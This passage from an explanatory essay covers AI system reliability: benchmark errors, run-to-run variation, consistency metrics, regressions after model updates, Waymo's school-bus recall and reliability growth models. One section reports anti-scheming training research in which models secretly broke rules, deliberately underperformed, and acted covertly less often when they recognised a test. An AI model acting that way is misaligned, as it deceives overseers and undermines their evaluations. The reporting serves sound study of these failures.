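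The questions contained all the necessary information, and other models answered them correctly, so these errors were not irreducible in any of the four senses. On ten of the fourteen text benchmarks, at least one model made no errors on the cleaned questions. This is good evidence against a high minimum error rate but weak evidence of near-perfect reliability, because each of those ten samples had only 100 to 273 questions and a model may answer differently on another attempt. The error rates also come from models dating from January 2025 or earlier, which newer models have overtaken.

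Cleaning a benchmark removes ambiguous questions, but users continue to ask them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and receives an answer about mobile phones. Only the user knows which kind they mean, and training on other people's questions cannot supply that information with certainty. An assistant can avoid the error by asking, but if it must answer immediately, it will sometimes be wrong.

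## Why does an AI system fail at a task it has already done correctly?

An AI system can also fail on a clear question that it answered correctly a minute earlier. A chatbot asked the same question twice usually gives two different replies, and sometimes only one is right. The ticket website's results also varied, because they depended on timing, but programmers would treat that as a fault and fix it, whereas some of the variation in language models is deliberate.

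### Where the variation comes from

The software around a language model chooses each token by a random draw based on the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are chosen. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. If one token has a probability of 90 per cent and the only alternative has 10 per cent, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the more likely token to about 99 per cent. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. A poor draw can do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot, because one token may decide which tool the agent uses, and its later steps depend on what that tool returns.

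Replies can differ even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Rabanser and colleagues, citing 2025 work by He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, list this among the reasons runs differ at temperature zero. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

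Sensitivity to wording, described earlier, can make a system fail at a task it has already done correctly, without any randomness. A reworded question is a new input to the system, even though the user considers it the same task.

### What an average success rate leaves out

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts. If every attempt independently has a 90 per cent chance of success, the agent completes a given task five times in a row with probability 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. If it always solves the same 90 per cent of tasks and never the others, it completes 90 per cent of tasks five times in a row.

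Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a score for outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) × Σ(2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, and pₜ is the share of runs on task t that succeed. A task adds the most to the score if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and nothing if the agent solves it in exactly half the runs.

| Agent | Average success | Five successes in a row | Consistency |
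|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 59% | 0.64 |
| Always solves 80% of tasks, solves the rest half the time | 90% | 81% | 0.80 |
| Always solves 90% of tasks, never the rest | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

When an agent fails the same tasks every time, engineers can identify those tasks by testing and give them to someone else. They can't make such a list for an agent whose failures vary from one attempt to the next, although a second attempt usually works if somebody notices the failure.

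The score does not measure correctness. An agent that fails every task every time scores 1, and an agent with a 10 per cent chance of success on every task scores 0.64, the same as one with a 90 per cent chance. Estimates from a few runs tend to be too high. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task would score about 0.2 on average, although its true score is zero.

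### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, running code or reading files. The researchers kept 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench and discarded the 24 with known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, lack that setting and ran with their usual randomness.

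All the models had low outcome consistency, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task. The agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order. On GAIA, the amount of computing they used for the same task also varied widely.

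To test sensitivity to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user. A full sentence about the latest census became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" They divided each agent's accuracy on the rewritten tasks by its accuracy on the originals, capping the ratio at 1. Many models lost accuracy, some much more than others, and the latest models improved only modestly.

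Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools malfunctioned or data arrived in a new format. In the malfunction test, software simulated a timeout, server error or similar fault in 20 per cent of tool calls. In the format test, it renamed data fields and changed times such as 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM. Server errors did less harm than casually worded requests, but the malfunction test was milder than the 20 per cent figure suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30 per cent chance of recovery on the first retry, 50 per cent on the second and 70 per cent on the third. About one fault in ten would then reach the agent, or about 2 per cent of all calls.

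The researchers also asked each agent how confident it was in its result. Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. Another language model judged the transcripts for violations of the airline's rules. It found fewer violations by recent models, and the most common were wrong charges or refunds.

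An overall score combining consistency, robustness and the quality of these confidence estimates rose only slightly over the two years, while accuracy rose steadily. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA. These two benchmarks cover few of the jobs that agents do, and the researchers used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. They also note that agents may need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy, which would make them less consistent than the tests suggest. Some of the variation on τ-bench may have come from the simulated customer that talks to the agent.

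Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough model will also be reliable, so measuring reliability separately is redundant. They accept this for a perfect model, which never varies because it always succeeds. But they reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. The objection still has some support for models that are less than perfect, because under their formula an agent with a 99 per cent chance of success on every task already scores 0.96 for consistency. Tasks that models nearly always get right are therefore the best test of how much measuring consistency adds to measuring accuracy.

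### Easy questions, sixteen attempts

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google researchers published in November 2026, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, which differ in names, order or layout and sometimes in the right answer. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question and used the results to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. If one of the six runs on a question is wrong, the estimated chance of four correct attempts at it falls from 1 to one third, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four runs leave out the wrong one.

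The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86 per cent on the sixteen-attempt measure. The table's last column shows what the sixteen-attempt score would be if a model had the same independent chance of success on every attempt at every question.

| Model | Single try | All sixteen attempts | Expected with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
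| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

All six models did much better than the figures in the last column, so their failures were concentrated on particular questions. The two measures also rank the models in nearly the same order, which is consistent with the objection. But the models differ more in repeated use than their single-try scores suggest. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind over sixteen tries.

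These figures do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier set had got wrong. People who tried one question from each group, once and without tools, were right 91 per cent of the time. Because nobody tested them repeatedly, the figures do not show that people are more consistent.

Failing one question was only weakly related to failing its close variants. For the 12 best models, most groups of variants with any failure had exactly one failed question. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions had few failures. Some feature of that question must have made it harder for models, even though reviewers had checked that all four questions followed the same logic.

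Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer raised its sixteen-attempt score from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on questions that required reading images. Errors in visual perception made up about 73 per cent of all wrong answers.

### Identical output is not correct output

Engineers can remove much of the variation between runs. They can set the temperature to zero, which ends the random draws. They can also write the server's arithmetic routines to add each request's numbers in the same order, whatever else the server is processing, though this usually slows the server. With both changes, the same input produces the same output.

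If an agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on every task instead had one permanent outcome for each task, about 90 tasks in 100 would always succeed and ten would always fail, assuming those outcomes were typical of its earlier runs. The chance of five successes in a row on a task would rise from 59 to 90 per cent, but the average success rate would still be 90 per cent. Someone whose task was among the ten could no longer get a different result by trying again, although rewording the request might help.

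Removing randomness also doesn't help with questions that a model always gets wrong. Across the 18 models in Google's test, such questions accounted for about half the shortfall on the sixteen-attempt measure. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they account for nearly all of its shortfall. The model is wrong on 2.2 per cent of single tries, and the chance that four tries at a question are all wrong, averaged across questions, is 2.1 per cent.

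Pan and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting a correct answer as a failure if it rests on invalid reasoning. By this standard, a system that repeats a correct answer may be failing each time.

Variation between runs is weak evidence of intrinsic errors, because engineers can remove much of it and a success on a second attempt shows that the model can do the task. The residual failure rate depends on the errors that remain once the output is stable.

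### Long tasks and the constant failure rate

A long task requires many successes in a row, so an agent that can do every step may still fail at the whole task. The research organisation METR measures this by timing skilled people on software tasks and then giving the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) cautions that the time horizon is not how long an agent can work on its own, since agents are usually much faster than people.

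Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If λ is that failure rate and h is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is

S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for a program with a constant failure rate, with minutes of human work in place of hours of running time. It would hold if a task consisted of many small steps that each might fail independently, and one failed step ruined the whole task. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour ones.

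METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes. From that figure, Ord's formula predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's own estimate of 15. The formula fitted the data for six agents about as well as METR's curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. Human success rates fell more slowly on long tasks than the formula predicts, perhaps because people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

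Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption on later data, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here, s sets the time scale. With k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with k below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Based on these estimates, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate.

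The choice of formula matters most when users need high reliability. If an agent has a 50 per cent chance of success on one-hour tasks, a constant failure rate implies a 99 per cent chance on tasks of up to 52 seconds. With k = 0.6, the limit is about three seconds. Hamilton's formula fitted no better than METR's. Ord notes that the two differ by a factor of about 20 at the 99 per cent level.

The failure rate can fall across a set of tasks even if it stays constant within each one, as Ord pointed out in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each hour of work on half of all tasks, and a 10 per cent chance on the other half. It completes 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and (81 + 1)/2, or 41 per cent, of two-hour tasks. If it had a 50 per cent chance of getting through each hour on every task, it would complete only 25 per cent of two-hour tasks. The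 failure rate seems to fall because most of the tasks still in progress after the first hour are easy ones.

Repeated runs can help separate these explanations, because runs of the same task agree more often if tasks differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that in METR's data, all of an agent's runs of a task had the same result 83 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent if runs were independent. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) used such repeated runs and found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task. The estimates for some leading models suggested a rising rate, but only on the assumption that the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one.

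Zhao then tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous result. The model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each at lengths of 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the same chain continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop with chains of 48 and 96 steps. The biggest cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Both models were small and the task was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents doing real work. But the result shows that a model can become less reliable at a step it usually gets right when that step is part of a longer task.

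Minutes of human work may also be an inconsistent measure of exposure to failure. At a constant failure rate, a system that succeeds on 90 per cent of three-minute tasks would succeed on 35 per cent of 30-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, the latest from 2026, and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans about two minutes and those that take 30. The human times are uncertain too, since experts estimated 29 per cent of them. METR (2026) reports that its results for newer models depend more on the method of analysis, because those models complete most of its tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered their 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

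## What happens when developers try to fix an AI model?

Developers who want an AI system to stop repeating a failure can change the model or the software around it. A programmer who repairs the handwritten spam filter can add an exception for one supplier's address. Only messages from that address are then treated differently, and anyone who reads the code can confirm this. The usual remedies for a trained model have wider effects:

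- **Retraining:** developers run the training again with new or corrected examples, which produces a new set of parameters.
- **Further training on failures:** they start from the existing parameters and adjust them using examples of the mistake and the right answer.
- **Changed instructions:** they rewrite the text that the model receives before each request. The parameters stay the same, but every reply now depends on the new text.
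- **Output filters:** a separate program checks each reply and blocks some of them, while the model goes on making the same errors.

A filter can increase the number of failures, depending on how engineers count them. Suppose a model gives ten wrong replies in 1,000, and a filter blocks eight of them along with 1 per cent of the right ones. Users now see two wrong replies instead of ten, but about 18 requests get no answer. If a missing answer counts as a failure, the total rises from ten to about 20.

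### Why training on one failure changes other answers

The simple trained filter described earlier has one parameter per word and blocks a message if its words' parameters add up to more than, say, 5. A genuine invoice contains "wire" (3), "transfer" (2) and "invoice" (1), so its total is 6 and the filter blocks it. Training on this mistake lowers the parameter of every word in the message. If each falls by 0.5, the total drops to 4.5 and the filter lets the invoice through.

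A scam that contains "wire", "transfer" and "urgent" (0.6) used to total 5.6, so the filter correctly blocked it. After the training step it totals 4.6, and the filter delivers it.

The size of this side effect follows from the arithmetic. Write w for the list of parameters and x for the list of words in the invoice, with a 1 for each word present and a 0 for each word absent. The invoice's total is w · x, and a training step of size η changes w to w − ηx. The total of any other message z then changes by

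−η(x · z)

Here x · z is the number of words the two messages share. The scam shares two words with the invoice, so its total falls by 2 × 0.5, or 1. A message that shares no words with the invoice keeps its old total. The filter's developers could therefore work out exactly which messages a repair would affect. In a large language model, requests about unrelated subjects use many of the same parameters, so developers mostly rely on testing to find out what else a repair has changed.

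The developers could also include the scam in the training examples. Lowering only the parameter for "invoice", by 1.5, would handle both examples correctly. But this protects only the cases someone thought to include. As *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains, ordinary training reduces the probability of error over all examples but does not constrain the result for any particular one.

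### Accuracy can rise while right answers turn wrong

A regression is a case that the old version of a system got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) studied regressions in image classifiers, which it called negative flips. It proposed training the new model to agree with the old one, with extra weight on the examples that the old one had classified correctly. Combining several networks to serve as the old model reduced regressions further without lowering the new model's accuracy.

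Average accuracy can hide regressions because it depends only on a difference:

change in accuracy = (newly right − newly wrong) / number of cases

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured both improvements and regressions between versions of language models that anyone can download. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 correctly. Its successor, Qwen3, scored 2.1 percentage points higher, a net gain of about 63 questions. But Qwen3 got 365 of the questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly wrong, so it must have correctly answered about 428 that Qwen2.5 had missed.

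Some of their other results were:

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right before the update | Wrong after it | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Harder mathematics (MATH) | +7.5 points | 3,437 | 180 | 5.2% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Harder mathematics (MATH) | +23.6 points | 1,139 | 228 | 20.0% |
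| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Harder mathematics (MATH) | +1.8 points | 449 | 248 | 55.2% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Programming (HumanEval) | +6.1 points | 115 | 12 | 10.4% |

If a customer tests a model and then uses it only for the tasks it passed, an update can only add failures. If those tasks were like the MATH questions that Qwen2.5 answered correctly, the customer's failure rate would rise from zero to 5.2 per cent with an update that raised the published score by 7.5 points.

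Guessing probably explains part of the loss on MMLU-Pro. Suppose that Qwen2.5 knew the answers to 35 per cent of the questions and guessed the rest at random from ten options. It would score 41.5 per cent, which matches its actual score, and about 195 of its right answers would be lucky guesses. If the new model guessed again on the same questions, it would get about 175 of those wrong, which is nearly half of the 365 lost answers. Sheng and Lu's data fit this explanation for multiple-choice questions. In random pairs of one lost and one retained MMLU-Pro question, the old model had been less confident about the lost one 74 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the update. On HumanEval the figure was only 44 to 64 per cent, where 50 is chance, so low confidence does not explain those regressions well.

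Randomness between runs can also look like regression. If two versions each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, then in a single try of each, the old version will be right and the new one wrong 24 per cent of the time, even though nothing has changed. Sheng and Lu set the temperature to zero to make their results repeatable. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two of the same updates by asking each version every question ten times and counting a change only if it was large compared with the variation between runs.

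All these models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Sheng and Lu excluded models that reason before answering. The updates were also complete new releases, which change much more than a targeted repair would. The percentages therefore do not apply to a small correction of a leading model, but such a correction can still make some right answers wrong without lowering overall accuracy, if it fixes at least as many others.

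Developers can limit the damage by penalising regressions during training. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues start from the requirement that regressions stay at zero or below a fixed limit, then relax it into a penalty. Developers can also keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10 per cent of requests. In their best case, on HumanEval, it repaired five of 17 regressions but lost about two of the new model's right answers, a net gain of three problems out of 164. They chose the signal for predicting the new model's errors after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might do worse.

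Replacing a component outside the model can cause regressions too. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined systems that search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model. When newer search methods replaced an older one, they sometimes missed passages that the old method had found. Few of these misses turned a right answer into a wrong one, mainly because the model had usually been wrong even with the passage. But across three new search methods, 79 of the misses were on questions the system had been answering correctly, and in 76 of those cases its answer was wrong after the change.

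### Waymo's school-bus recall

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, schools in Texas and Georgia reported that driverless cars operated by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, were driving past such buses. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

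The failure was itself a regression, introduced by a Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025. The software already had features to keep Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how it predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly register that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

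Waymo engineers identified this behaviour in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the behaviour and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, after every car had received the new software.

So far, the case looks like repairing an ordinary program, with a known cause and a specific change. The filing does not distinguish the parts of the software that Waymo trained from the parts its engineers wrote.

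The violations continued. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had written on 5 November to reassure it about the updates. Some of the cars involved in those five may not yet have received the correction, but that cannot explain the later cases. By mid-January the district's total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Education Week (2026) reported that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. That period began before the August release, so some of the nine may have had another cause.

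At least one later violation had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from a remote human assistant. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

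The correction to the priority rule could not have prevented this, but someone counting violations would see the same failure as before. Whether Waymo's repair worked therefore depends on whether it was meant to remove one cause or to stop its cars from passing school buses.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It had found that most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software fix. NHTSA will use the query to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public and that the query is not a finding against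 the company.

"Most" is hard to interpret without that total, because the cars ran the faulty release for only about two months. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the nine weeks before the correction and 20 in the 40 school weeks after it. Then 62 per cent of the incidents happened after the correction, even though the weekly rate fell by 62 per cent. The amount of driving may also have changed. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week when it opened its original inquiry in October 2025. The number of stopped school buses the cars met would be a better measure of exposure.

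Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the company says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. Both statements could be true, but citations are an incomplete count because a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited.

The Safety Board is also still investigating. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the board had added an incident of 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

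A separate Waymo recall in 2026 covered cars that could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The remedy was still under development, according to an NHTSA notice, so Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars operate and updated their maps. If the limits work, the cars will encounter fewer flooded roads, but they will not handle those roads any better.

### Training a model not to act covertly

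Developers can also use training to discourage a whole type of behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research tried to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly in a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, describes the work. The researchers trained the models to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting, then tested them in more than 180 situations unlike those in training.

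OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 13 per cent of cases before this training and 0.4 per cent afterwards. In the National Research Council's terms, the fix effectiveness factor was about 0.97. The remaining rate is low for a single task but would produce about 4,000 covert actions in a million tasks of the same kind. Testers also found more misbehaviour when they made further attempts to provoke it.

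Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that some of the drop came from models recognising that they were being tested. The models often wrote in their reasoning that someone seemed to be evaluating them. When the researchers varied this awareness, models acted covertly less often if they believed they were in a test and more often if they did not. If recognising tests explains part of the drop, the rate in ordinary use would be higher than 0.4 per cent.

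A second round of the same training might not be as effective as the first, because the remaining cases are the ones the first round failed to change, and the second may fail for the same reason. If it were as effective, it would reduce 0.4 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

### When the fault is in ordinary code

Some failures that users blame on a model have nothing to do with its parameters. In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the replies had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the problem to three bugs in the software and servers that run the models:

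- **Misdirected requests:** from 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised this to 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- **Corrupted output:** on 25 August engineers installed a wrong setting on some servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a reply in English might contain Thai characters.
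- **A compiler bug:** a compiler translates a program into instructions for a chip. This one had a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

Engineers addressed the problems without retraining a model. They corrected the routing and removed the wrong setting. For the compiler bug, they undid the change that had exposed it and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

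These bugs resembled, in several ways, the failures that people consider peculiar to AI. The compiler bug appeared only with certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests, and it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem, which also hid the compiler bug. Engineers removed the workaround the following August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the compiler bug.

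The model's own errors made the bugs harder to notice. Anthropic admits that its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy tests. As a rough example, suppose a model normally fails on 10 per cent of requests, but on 20 per cent of misdirected ones. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misdirected, the overall failure rate rises only to 10.08 per cent. To have a good chance of detecting that rise, engineers would need to score more than two million requests from before the change and as many from after it. If 16 per cent were misdirected, about 6,000 of each would be enough.

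This case weakens the claim that AI failures are different, because an observer who saw only the replies could have mistaken all three bugs for limits of the model. Engineers can distinguish such bugs from the model's limits by keeping the parameters fixed and changing the software. If the failures stop when they restore an earlier version of the software or run the same model on other hardware, the cause lies outside the parameters. Such causes include bad routing, broken tools and out-of-date databases. If a correctly installed model still rounds a whole number of buses up to the next one, as in the example from Vendrow and colleagues, engineers can't fix the error by changing the software or hardware around it.

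Some failures fall between ordinary software bugs and model errors. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a procedure after it has been replaced. Its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. Each part of the system may have worked as designed. Deleting the old document would remove this particular error, while training the model to check dates would only make such errors less common.

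The three bugs at one company show why a record of failures needs to include the cause of each one before anyone treats the total as the model's own error rate. Three bugs from a single company are not enough to estimate what share of AI failures ordinary repairs could remove.

### Does a lower failure rate count as fault removal?

In the Jelinski-Moranda model, removing a fault reduces its contribution to the failure rate to zero and leaves everything else unchanged. Retraining may do neither. If a system fails at rate λ, the targeted failures make up λᵢ of it, the repair removes a fraction d of those, and regressions add r, the new rate is

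λ − dλᵢ + r

Suppose a system fails on ten of every 1,000 tasks, and four of those failures are the kind developers are trying to fix. If retraining removes 90 per cent of those four but causes one new failure per 1,000 tasks, the total falls from 10 to 7.4 per 1,000. If it causes four new failures, the total rises to 10.4. The number of new failures depends on what users ask for, so the same update can help one customer and harm another.

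A model that fails less often in actual use is more reliable. But saying that developers removed the fault implies that the failure won't come back under other conditions, which a rate measured under one set of conditions cannot establish. That claim is justified when developers can state what triggers the failure, as Anthropic could for its routing error, and show that it no longer happens under those conditions. Training that makes covert actions rarer in tests does not meet this standard.

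Repeated retraining could lead to either long-run result discussed earlier. Suppose each round removes a fraction d of all current failures and adds r new ones. The failure rate then settles at r/d, where removals and additions balance. With d = 0.9 and r = 1 per 1,000 tasks, it never falls below about 1.1 per 1,000, even if no individual error is irreducible. If each round instead adds fewer new failures as the total falls, the rate can keep falling towards zero, as it does in conventional software despite faulty fixes.

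Sheng and Lu's figures weakly suggest that regressions become rarer. On the school mathematics test, the most accurate of the five old models had answered about 91 per cent of questions correctly, and its successor got 2.6 per cent of those questions wrong. The least accurate had answered about 42 per cent correctly, and its successor got 23.6 per cent of those wrong. Five updates of different models are too few to establish a trend, and testing for one would require many successive updates of one system.

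Some AI systems may soon update themselves too often for that kind of comparison. Pan and colleagues discuss systems that turn their own experience into lasting changes to their parameters. They recommend treating each change the system keeps as a separate repair, with its own version number and new tests, and having a person confirm important changes.

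## Do reliability growth models fit AI systems?

To check whether an AI system's failure rate approaches zero, researchers need a long record of its failures as developers keep changing it. Such records exist for driverless cars because companies update their software while testing it on public roads in California, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes the reports they must file.

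### Counting disengagements

In these tests, a person sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over. A disengagement occurs when the car leaves autonomous mode because its technology has failed or because the driver has to take control for safety. Either the car or the driver can trigger a disengagement. Hong and colleagues treat each disengagement as a failure and use miles driven instead of time.

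Raw disengagement counts are misleading because companies drive very different distances. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 disengagements and Zoox, another driverless-car company, reported 58. But Waymo's cars drove 2.7 million miles and Zoox's only 98,000, so Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as high.

To adjust for this, Min, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, modelled the daily rate of disengagements for car i as

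λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drives on day t, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the number of disengagements per thousand miles at that stage of testing. If λ₀ is 0.1, the expected number of disengagements is 0.005 on a day when the car drives 50 miles and 0.01 on a day when it drives 100. A change in λ₀ therefore reflects a change in the rate per mile, not in how much the car drives.

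### Fitting the standard curves

Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, fitted the Musa-Okumoto and Gompertz growth models to earlier disengagement records from Waymo and General Motors' Cruise. Waymo had driven over 1.4 million miles in California since 2014, and Cruise about 141,000 since 2015. In the Musa-Okumoto model, the failure rate falls from the start. In the S-shaped Gompertz model, failures arrive slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, as they might if testers needed time to learn where to look.

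The Musa-Okumoto curve typically missed the recorded totals by about 2.5 disengagements for each company, while the Gompertz curve missed by 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise. Merkel then fitted the models to the first two thirds of the months and compared their forecasts with the data from the remaining months. Musa-Okumoto predicted somewhat too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise. The fitting procedure found no plausible Gompertz curve for either company over this shorter period.

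The close fits to the full records are weaker evidence than they look, because Merkel used running totals. Each month's total includes all the earlier ones, so the points form a fairly smooth rising line that many curves can fit. Forecasts are a better test, but there were only two.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied eight conventional reliability growth models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, they used the models to forecast the distance to the next one. They knew of only one growth model designed for AI software, a modified version of Musa-Okumoto, and did not use it.

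Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, so the researchers recalibrated them, using each model's past errors to correct its next forecast. For example, if a model has often given a 30 per cent chance of a disengagement within some distance, and one has occurred in half of those cases, the recalibrated forecast is 50 per cent.

This removed most of the bias. Four of the five models plotted then put the median distance to the next disengagement at roughly 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Goel-Okumoto still predicted a longer distance and was less accurate after the 400th disengagement. It assumes that the failure rate falls exponentially, so Waymo's rate probably fell more slowly than that. Many rare faults or a constant residual failure rate could have this effect.

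Zhao and colleagues also warn that accurate past forecasts do not guarantee that the next one will be accurate. An update could greatly increase the failure rate, and the forecast would not change until the new version failed.

### Comparing them with a flexible curve

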